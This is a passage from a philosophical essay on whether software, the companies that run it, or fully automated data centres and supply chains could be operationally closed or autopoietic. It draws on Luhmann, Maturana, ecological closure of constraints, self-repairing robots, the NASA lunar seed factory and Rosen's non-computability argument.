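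In Luhmann's theory, the technician and the data centre are both indispensable to the system but outside it. The theory would therefore allow a closed system whose hardware other people maintain, but that system would be the company's communications, and the hardware and the running program would be part of its surroundings.

Zönnchen and colleagues call a data centre and a working neural network "allopoietic" because outsiders build them, they rely on outside inputs, and they cannot reproduce their own components. They do find a modest loop in computing, since programs translate human-written code into machine instructions, and machines thereby help to make other machines' programs. They add that, from another perspective, human developers are the real makers of software.

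A footnote mentions that language models have begun to write code, but the paper does not pursue the point. That was reasonable in May 2025, when the paper was published, but it is harder to justify now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. The conclusion about the data centre still holds, because writing code does not manufacture the chips.

Reichel (2011) went further and described technology as a closed system of its own, whose operations either work or fail, and Watson and Romic (2024) treated ChatGPT as a self-producing part of that system. Zönnchen and colleagues object that neither account shows re-entry, Luhmann's term for a system's use of the distinction between itself and its surroundings within its own operations. Science does something similar when scientists examine whether its methods for finding the truth are sound. The immune system distinguishes the body's cells from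 invaders, but it does not observe itself doing so. Zönnchen and colleagues doubt that language models will ever achieve re-entry, though they don't rule it out.

Re-entry matters for Luhmann's theory of meaning, but operational closure doesn't require it. Varela applied his concept of closure to the immune system, which on this account lacks re-entry. So a language model's failure to reflect on itself is no reason to deny that it is closed. The fact that it can't make or renew its components is a much better reason to deny that it is autopoietic.

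Software can still contribute to the company's communications. Zönnchen and colleagues borrow the term "artificial communication" from the sociologist Elena Esposito for exchanges in which people respond to a program's output as they would to a message, although the program does not understand that output. When Claude proposes a code change and an engineer approves it, both the proposal and the approval could count as communications. On Luhmann's theory, the engineer is not part of the company, but the model's text can be.

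### Maturana's objection

Škerlep points out in *Maturana pred Luhmannom* that Maturana developed autopoiesis solely as a model of organisms and that Luhmann transferred it to social systems in 1984. Maturana objected to the transfer. Molecules in a cell produce other molecules, but somebody has to read a message and answer it, so a theory that puts people outside the system leaves out the people who produce the replies. In Maturana's account, a society consists of living beings who go on living through their dealings with one another.

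Maturana was not complaining that societies depend on things outside themselves. In the Telepolis interview *The second creation*, he recalls reading the biologist Julian Huxley while lying close to death in a sanatorium. Huxley thought evolutionary progress meant growing independence from the environment. Maturana, who was then completely dependent on his surroundings, concluded that Huxley must be wrong.

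A defender of Luhmann can reply that no single person produces a communication either. A sale needs a buyer and a seller, and neither one's thoughts amount to a sale. Similarly, most reactions in a cell would hardly happen without enzymes. But the cell makes its own enzymes, whereas a company's communications, such as invoices, don't produce the accountants they depend on.

I think Maturana is right about autopoiesis, but Luhmann's loop could still be operationally closed, which requires less than autopoiesis does. Ordering, invoicing and paying do keep one another going, and they would soon stop if nobody responded to the orders and invoices.

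The software is not a closed system in its own right under either Maturana's or Luhmann's theory. Maturana would class it as equipment that the members of a society use, and Luhmann places the machinery in the social system's environment.

### Apple trees, bees and farmers

Luhmann's loop leaves out physical upkeep, the main issue in the argument about software, but a model from ecology includes it. In 2014, Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani argued that separate organisms can together have closure of constraints. Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues summarize the idea in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (2016), using a minimal ecosystem through which carbon atoms flow.

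Plants take carbon from the air and build it into leaves and fruit. Animals eat some of these and build the carbon into their own bodies. Decomposers break down dead plants and animals and release nutrients that plants need. Each group channels the flow of carbon without being used up as a group, and each depends on another, whereas nothing in the water cycle does both.

The 2016 paper extends the account to people, using the example of apple growing in Chapada Diamantina, a region of Brazil. The trees feed wild bees, the bees pollinate the flowers so that fruit can form, and soil organisms decompose fruit and release nutrients for the trees. Farmers manage the trees, and public banks influence the farmers by choosing which kind of agriculture to fund. Domesticated apple trees cannot reproduce without people, so the farmer has the same role as Butler's bee.

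An apple tree may be the closest living counterpart to a commercial language model. People propagate both for what they produce and spend some of the proceeds on maintaining them. But a tree in an abandoned orchard can keep growing leaves and wood for years, while an abandoned server can't replace its own chips. The tree is operationally closed by itself and also part of a larger loop of sales and upkeep, while the model is at most part of that loop.

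Some philosophers of ecology argue that closed ecosystems are rare, apart from small ones such as the pool of water in a bromeliad (the 2014 example), because species come and go too freely. Defenders of ecosystem closure reply that only some of the constraints have to depend on one another, and the rest can come from outside. Montévil and Mossio's definition allows this, but that also makes it easier for a company to qualify as closed.

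Philosophers who work with closure of constraints disagree about that further step. Mossio and Bich are sceptical, but Nunes-Neto and colleagues suggest that the idea applies, at least in principle, to systems that include farmers and banks.

### Where the loop stops

If a loop may pass through anyone who earns money from it, almost every product belongs to one. A toaster factory sells toasters and uses the money to pay its staff and repair its machines, which make more toasters. The staff buy bread from a baker, who buys flour from a mill, and the factory's customers earn their money elsewhere. Montévil and Mossio's largest closed set might then be the whole economy and the farmland that feeds it, which would include toasters as well as Claude.

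The company's legal boundary is smaller, with its staff and property inside and its suppliers outside. But a company could dismiss its technicians and rehire them through a contractor, and the same people would replace the same disks. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace some of its short-term computing contracts with its own dedicated infrastructure. If ownership determined closure, a company could become more closed by signing a deed, even if the hardware stayed the same.

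Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence is stricter. As in their example of people who hunt and people who cook, a technician's wages support the technician's body only through shops and kitchens, so neither the company nor the toaster factory is strictly closed. This conclusion assumes that the member of the set is the technician. If the member is the work of repairing servers, the wages support it directly, because few technicians would do it unpaid.

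Ecologists also have trouble drawing boundaries, because ecosystems merge at their edges. One approach is to look for groups of species that have more links with one another than with other species. A company would probably appear as such a group on a map of who deals with whom, but a large number of links doesn't show which things would stop working without which others.

*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) argues for a looser standard, under which a description of functions is adequate as long as it helps people understand what they are studying. An economist could then draw the system's boundary around a firm on one day and an industry on the next. This standard doesn't work if closure determines what has something at stake, because whether a company had interests would then depend on a researcher's convenience.

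A better test is to ask what each supplier would stop doing if the company shut down. Power stations would go on supplying other customers, and most technicians would find other jobs. The company depends on them but they don't depend on it, just as a virus depends on a plant cell that doesn't need the virus. The power stations and the technicians' livelihoods are therefore outside the loop. The company's own sales and planning are inside it, and so is a data centre that would close if its only tenant left. With $895 billion promised, some suppliers may come to depend on Anthropic so heavily that they belong inside as well.

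By this test, the chip factories remain outside the system as long as they have enough other customers. The company then resembles an insect symbiont that maintains its own loop of processes using parts it cannot make.

The toaster factory also passes the test for operational closure, but this doesn't show that toasters are closed, because a part of a closed network need not be closed itself. A toaster does nothing more for the factory once it is sold, whereas Claude keeps producing what the company sells, so a baker's oven is a better comparison. The oven has a function in the bakery, as a mitochondrion does in a cell, but nobody thinks this makes the oven care whether the bakery fails.

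The company is closed and precarious, and it regulates itself, which Di Paolo and Thompson also require. For instance, when short-term computing proved expensive, Anthropic set about replacing it. By these criteria, a company has a stronger claim to a point of view than its model does. An enactivist who finds this absurd could say that the managers do the regulating and that the stakes are theirs. But a manager can take another job when the company fails, so the manager's stakes are not quite the same as the company's.

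Claude carries out more of the steps in the loop than an oven does. It does the work that customers pay for, writes most of the code and helps build the next model. If software also took over planning, purchasing and fault diagnosis, the loop would depend on people mainly to make, move or repair physical objects.

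## Machines that repair, power and build themselves

Machines can also do some of the work of making, moving and repairing physical objects. If they did all of it, software would no longer depend on people for its upkeep. Someone could still deny that the software is operationally closed, but only for other reasons, such as what the machines are made of or which system maintains them.

### A robot that orders its own parts

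The neuroscientist Anil Seth cites the lack of autopoiesis as a reason to doubt that AI systems are conscious. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* quotes his definition, in which autopoietic systems "continually regenerate their own material components" and actively maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness requires autopoiesis, but he replies that an AI system could be autopoietic anyway.

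He imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards the light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its left leg, for example, it orders a new part, scans the delivery, rejects anything incompatible and replaces the old one. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks, and the robot replaces the damaged piece.

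One objection is that the robot doesn't make the parts that are delivered to it. Schwitzgebel answers that people also need nutrients they cannot make, and sometimes order them online. He adds that the robot could do a little manufacturing, such as joining three delivered pieces into a leg.

The robot also replaces parts only now and then, whereas Seth's definition includes the word "continually". Schwitzgebel sees no reason why renewal must be continuous. If it must be, he suggests putting the robot in an acidic environment that constantly eats away its shell, and giving it capillaries that recoat the shell with lacquer from a refillable bag.

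The reply about timing is convincing, since an adult skeleton also takes about ten years to renew itself, and tooth enamel never does. The reply about deliveries is weaker. The body builds a vitamin into an enzyme whose protein it has made itself, but a machine receives a leg as a finished working part. The closest human case is a patient who lives on a series of transplanted organs. Joining three pieces doesn't change much if a factory made the motor in each one.

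The robot still seems to be operationally closed. Its computations direct the repairs, the repairs keep the computer and the solar panel working, and the panel powers the computations. If nobody else looked after the robot, each would eventually stop without the others. Villalobos and Dewhurst's mobile Turing machine could find fuel but couldn't repair itself, and this robot can do both. However, it produces hardly any of its own components, so it is a better example of operational closure than of the autopoiesis Seth has in mind.

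### Robots that absorb other robots

Engineers have built a simple version of a robot that replaces its own parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes robots made entirely of identical motorized bars. Each bar weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end lets it attach to other bars at a wide range of angles.

"Robot Metabolism" sets two conditions for calling a process robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components. The only things that may come from outside are energy and robots or robot parts.

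In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5% faster down a gentle slope.

The tetrahedral robot moved faster with the stick because each cycle was shorter, although it covered less distance per cycle. Without the stick, it moved 0.267 of a body length in each 36-second cycle, or about 0.0074 body lengths per second. With the stick, it moved 0.198 of a body length in each 16-second cycle, or about 0.0124 body lengths per second, but it was also more erratic and tended to turn off its path.

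The robot could also replace a part. When a bar's battery is nearly flat, the bar contracts and detaches from its neighbours. In one demonstration, a tetrahedron latched on to a fresh bar, dropped the dead one it had been using as a walking stick, and walked on with the new one.

People did much of the work in these experiments. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, partly by starting pre-programmed movements. The team built each bar from more than $200 of materials and designed the course. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts at forming a tetrahedron, and the bars first formed one on the sixth try after the last adjustment. When a finished robot lifted the bars from above, three of the last ten attempts succeeded. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, the bars formed the flat shape with a tail 44.3% of the time but never formed a tetrahedron.

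Calling this "metabolism" stretches the word, because an animal breaks down its food and builds tissue from it, while these robots take in working parts that somebody has already made. The design does help a group that has to look after itself. Because all the parts are alike, the robots can take spares from any that break, so some of them could keep going for a while after deliveries stopped.

### Robot technicians

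Data-centre robots service the hardware that language models run on. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) relays WIRED's reporting that Meta is testing robots from three manufacturers. The robots' jobs include swapping network cables, restarting servers, pushing loose components back into place and cutting power to equipment.

Two robots, each with two arms, have worked on cables at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They are slower than human technicians, and people supervise them. A Meta worker told WIRED that a system able to swap cables reliably might remove up to 80% of the work in some jobs.

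Other machines at Meta have more basic problems. Its inventory robots can have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some machines between buildings by hand. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

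Microsoft is working towards what it calls self-maintaining data centres. Its paper *CRAFT* describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for NVIDIA's GB200 chips. In other experiments, one arm slid a tool inspired by chopsticks between the cables to clear a space, and a second arm inserted a part into the port behind them. These tasks are harder than pressing a power button, but they are only a few of those a technician does.

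Engineers who want to put data centres in orbit can't rely on technicians. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that if robots did all the physical work, they would have to make about 70 repairs and replacements of failed or worn-out parts a year for each megawatt of computing. Planned replacements, made partly to keep up with better hardware, would add another 323 to 349 a year.

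Robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on these jobs, and the station would need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year from Earth. The robots can also break down, and nobody has yet repaired a disabled service robot in orbit. People on the ground would make and launch all the spare parts and oversee the station.

### A factory on the Moon

In 1980, engineers at a ten-week summer study in California considered how to do without most of those deliveries. Their report, NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would mine the surface, make parts and build copies of itself. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, explains that 100 tons, about the mass of four Apollo lunar landers, seemed a load NASA could plausibly launch.

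The study called self-sufficiency "closure" and divided it into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can make and assemble all its own parts, and energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right form. It has information closure if it can control every process involved without outside instructions.

A factory may be able to make every kind of part but not enough of them. Freitas (1981) therefore examined quantitative materials closure, or whether the factory can obtain enough of each material. Moon rock, for example, contains plenty of silicon and aluminium but very little carbon.

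*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a completely closed factory must make every component and also every tool needed to manufacture the components. A lathe needs bearings, the bearings need a grinding machine, and the grinding machine needs parts of its own. Because the factory has a finite number of tools, this chain must eventually return to a tool already in it. Brown and Vittadello used the same reasoning to prove that every closed graph contains a cycle. A factory with full matter closure would therefore be self-sufficient and also contain loops of tools that make one another.

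According to the NASA study, space factories would probably not reach full closure at first. It cited estimates that they could reach 90–96%, with the rest coming from Earth as "vitamin parts". These might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

Total imports would grow with the number of factories. If the higher figure refers to mass, each new 100-ton factory needs 4 tons from Earth. After ten doublings, one factory would have become 1,024, and the 1,023 new ones would have needed 4,092 tons of imports. If the shipments stopped, the number of factories would stop growing, and existing ones would fail as their imported parts wore out.

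A factory could make 96% of itself and still import the chips its software runs on. Even if its other machinery maintained itself, the software would still depend on a chip factory on Earth.

The lunar factory, which nobody has built, could also be controlled from Earth. The chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) describes it as "remotely controlled", and Freitas and Merkle mention a version in which workers on Earth direct the operations and the computer on the Moon only manages the connection. This reverses the usual arrangement in a data centre, where machines do the computing and people do the physical work.

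### Four stages for a data centre

Suppose a program runs a data centre and all the machines that serve it, and nobody would step in if the program stopped. Its independence from people could grow in four stages.

**Robots swap the failed parts.** They replace the technician as the constraint that guides a spare part into place, so that constraint is now inside the system. The power supply and the factories that make the parts and robots are still outside it.

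This is already enough for a closed loop, because the program directs the robots, the robots keep the servers working, and the servers run the program. The robots must repair one another, since a robot can't easily replace its own broken arm. By Di Paolo and Thompson's definition, these processes are closed and precarious over the months or years that servers take to fail. The servers and robots also seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition, because each guides a process that maintains the other.

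A robot is an enabling condition for a data centre only if nobody would step in when it stopped. Meta's trials don't meet this condition, because technicians would swap the cables themselves if the robots stopped. The robots save technicians some work, but that wouldn't make them an enabling condition even if they did 80% of the job.

**The site makes its own power.** Solar panels, batteries and transformers, along with their upkeep, are now inside the system's boundary. The factories that make this equipment, the chips and the robots are still outside. In *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*, Ticong (2026) reports that machines from Built Robotics are helping to build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data centre. These robots help with installation, but the site in this example would have to maintain its power plant.

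Making power does less for closure than the robots do. The energy still comes from the sun, as it does for a leaf, so only the equipment that converts it changes. Turyshev's orbital data centre would make its own power with more than 5,600 square metres of solar panels, but would still get every new part from Earth.

**The site makes its own chips.** The chip factory is now part of the site, but outside companies still supply its machines, such as the ones that print circuits on silicon, and its very pure chemicals.

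The system now produces the hardware that its own program runs on. Chips control the factory that makes chips, much as the ribosomes and RNA polymerase of *Vidania*, the insect symbiont with the smallest genome, help to make each other. Robots have begun to do some of the assembly. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* ("Machines that make machines", 2026) reports that NVIDIA and Foxconn trained robots to assemble critical components for racks of GB300 chips. But assembling a rack from finished chips is closer to Schwitzgebel's robot joining the pieces of a leg than to making a chip.

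A site at this stage might not last longer without deliveries than one at an earlier stage. A data centre with a warehouse full of spare chips could run for years, while a chip factory could stop within weeks because it ran out of one chemical. Closure depends on which parts help to make one another, and a site without it can still run for a long time if it has enough spare parts.

**If machines run the whole supply chain**, the system includes the mines, refineries, transport and toolmaking factories. Only raw materials, energy, and conditions such as the ground and atmosphere stay outside it, and organisms don't maintain those conditions for themselves either.

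If every tool came from another tool in the network, this industry would meet even Rosen's strict standard, which humans fail because they can't make vitamin B12. It would then be hard to argue that the industry depends too much on others to be closed.

### Which system is closed at the last stage

Functionalists define a property by what a system does rather than what it is made of, so they have little reason to deny that the fourth stage is closed. Schwitzgebel calls autopoiesis "a high-level, functional concept". He quotes Maturana and Varela's remark that a system's organization specifies how its components relate but not their other properties. If so, steel and silicon parts can have the required relations just as proteins can.

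However, they would have to call the whole system of mines, factories, robots and computers closed, with the program as one part of it. One can object to most present software that it does nothing to sustain its machine. That objection would not apply to this program, which would do for its hardware roughly what the brainstem does for the lungs. But the brainstem's activity is closed only together with the rest of the body, and by the same reasoning the program's activity would be closed only together with the rest of the system, including the mines and factories.

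The program might also be replaceable. If the industry could switch to different control software without stopping, it would need some controller, but not this one. Even if the program could want to keep running, it might then be replaced while the closed system continued.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) objects that an AI system has no boundary of its own. The system runs on a static substrate continuous with the power grid, so an observer has to decide where it ends. The paper accepts that autopoiesis doesn't require any particular chemistry, but holds that an autopoietic network must produce its components from raw matter and, in doing so, generate the boundary that makes it a distinct subject.

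The fourth stage would meet the requirement about raw matter, which Schwitzgebel's robot does not. The requirement for a boundary is harder to meet, because an industry spread across a continent has no membrane and its trucks use the same roads as everyone else's. Such an industry could therefore be operationally closed without being autopoietic. Unless it built and repaired a wall that its machinery needed, a factory alone on the Moon would be easier to tell apart from its surroundings only because nothing else was nearby.

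*Conscious enactive computation* (Estrada, 2018) says that the thermostat's loop is closed at a single scale, whereas recent accounts require constraints to work across several. Schwitzgebel concedes that a human being maintains itself at more levels than his robot does, since cells and organs also maintain themselves, but he sees no reason why autopoiesis needs the extra levels. Counting levels also would not separate organisms sharply from machines. Estrada argues that even a classic Turing machine has two layers of constraint, and a fully automated industry would have many more.

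### Material turnover

Nave's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), argues that a system needs more than closure among precarious processes to have its own existence as a goal. Its structure must also depend on its activity. In this view, organisms not only survive the replacement of their material but depend on it, because they are made of parts that fall apart.

Her example is the control centre near Reading that balances supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. It lowers prices when there is too much power and calls on reserves when there is too little. The centre needs electricity from the grid it regulates. If it failed badly enough to balance the grid, it would have only its backup generators, and it would stop regulating when those ran out.

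Nave accepts that this is a loop of activities that depend on each other, but compares it to the water cycle. The centre's wires and transistors don't disintegrate when the current stops, so the centre can resume when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane are unstable, so without matter and energy the cell breaks down beyond repair.

A data centre at the first two stages is open to the same objection as the control centre, because it rebuilds none of its components. The case is less clear at the fourth stage, where the system rebuilds its parts and would not last without doing so. Hardware turns over faster than one might expect. Turyshev's one-megawatt station would have a mass of 50 to 75 tonnes and receive 6.6 tonnes of supplies a year, so it would receive its own mass in about 8 to 11 years. Some of that is packaging and consumables, so replacing the hardware itself would take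 longer.

One could conclude that cells and machines differ only in speed, since an automated industry could restart after a week without power but probably not after a century of rust. Organisms can pause too, as some frozen embryos have developed normally after their metabolism had stopped for decades. Being able to resume after a pause therefore can't by itself show that a system lacks what Nave is looking for.

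Besides speed, machines and cells differ in what causes their damage. Much of a machine's wear comes from use. Heat and current age a chip, so switching it off usually makes it last longer, whereas switching off a cell's metabolism at body temperature destroys it. A large share of the damage an industry has to repair therefore comes from its own activity, while a cell would fall apart even if it did nothing.

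Schwitzgebel's electromagnetic robot meets part of Nave's demand, because its body comes apart as soon as the power fails. But the pieces survive, and someone could reassemble them. The version in acid comes closer to meeting the demand, because its shell would dissolve if the robot stopped recoating it.

That version also makes the requirement look odd, because two robots could have the same design and program, yet only the one in the acid would have its existence as a goal. If an engineer gave that robot a more durable shell, it would be more likely to survive but would lose the goal. Nave could reply that the durable robot has nothing to strive for until something breaks. That fairly describes the robot between breakdowns, but it makes turnover a matter of how often a system must maintain itself. It doesn't show that a system that must do so every few years is not closed.

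López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a more specific criterion than turnover. They use the name "neomachine" for a constructed system that partly produces its own means of sensing and acting, can revise them over time, and does so in ways that depend on what keeps it going. It might be biological, chemical, hybrid or, eventually, fully artificial. Its substrate must help produce and repair the constraints that guide the computation, so adding more computation to a passive substrate would not produce a neomachine.

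Neurons clearly meet this condition because they rebuild themselves. Chips don't rebuild themselves, but at the fourth stage a factory elsewhere in the network would make new ones. Whether this counts depends on whether the parts that compute must also make their own replacements. Some parts of the body don't replace themselves. Red blood cells, for example, can't make proteins, and the bone marrow replaces them when they wear out. If the body's organization can include such cells, the fact that chips are made in separate factories is not a decisive objection.

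The requirement that a system can revise its sensing and acting could exclude some machines that are otherwise closed. A lunar factory that only made exact copies of itself would repair its sensors but never change what they detect. If a new kind of dust damaged its motors and none of its sensors could detect dust, it would keep replacing motors until it ran out. A system that could design and build a dust sensor and change its behaviour accordingly would be closer to a neomachine.

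Xenobots, one of López-Díaz and Gershenson's test cases, are tiny moving structures that biologists assemble from frog cells. They avoid the problem of substrate because the cells renew their own material. It is still unknown whether the assembled group can restore its links between sensing and acting after damage it has never encountered, or whether only the individual cells maintain themselves.

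### Rosen's claim that closure cannot be computed

Rosen gave a more general reason for thinking that no machine could be closed as an organism is. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that no computer program can fully model a system that produces everything that acts within it. He defined a machine as a system whose models can all be simulated by a Turing machine, so he concluded that an organism is not a machine.

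His model of a cell has three parts. The metabolism *f* turns materials *a* into products *b*, a repair system Φ uses the products to renew the metabolism, and a third function, β, renews the repair system:

f(a) = b, Φ(b) = f, β(f) = Φ.

Rosen makes the dependencies circular by having the products supply β. Calculating *b* then requires *f*, which requires Φ, which requires β, which comes from *b*. A program that works through its steps in order seems to have no step it can carry out first.

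Circular definitions don't always prevent computation, however. The equation *x* = 1 + *x*/2 defines *x* in terms of itself, but a computer can solve it by guessing 0 and repeatedly putting the result into the right-hand side, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the answer, 2. Programmers also write compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, in the same language that the compilers translate. The first version of such a compiler has to come from somewhere else, as every cell does.

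Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that Rosen's central proof was wrong and that some of its main terms were poorly defined. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen, defended the result the following year. In 2009, Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote Rosen's kind of closure in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language that can express any computation. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate it, although a fuller definition of life might still create obstacles.

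Rubin and colleagues defend a weaker claim than Rosen's. By "non-computable" they mean that a procedure for manipulating symbols can't fully capture how a system produces the conditions of its own existence, and they call this an interpretation. They don't rule out simulating a closed system. Their claim is easier to accept than Rosen's, since a simulation of metabolism doesn't nourish an organism, but unlike his, it gives no reason to think that closed machines are impossible.

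Even Rosen's original claim would not rule out the fourth stage. The claim is about what a program can model, but an automated industry consists of quarries, furnaces and robots as well as programs. The furnaces would still melt ore to make parts for new furnaces even if no algorithm could fully describe the whole industry. By Rosen's definition, such an industry would not be a machine, even though engineers had built it.

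His argument is stronger against a closed system that exists only inside a program. A programmer could simulate the whole lunar factory, with every simulated tool made by another simulated tool. But the computer running the simulation would still need a new disk from time to time, and the simulated factory could not make one.
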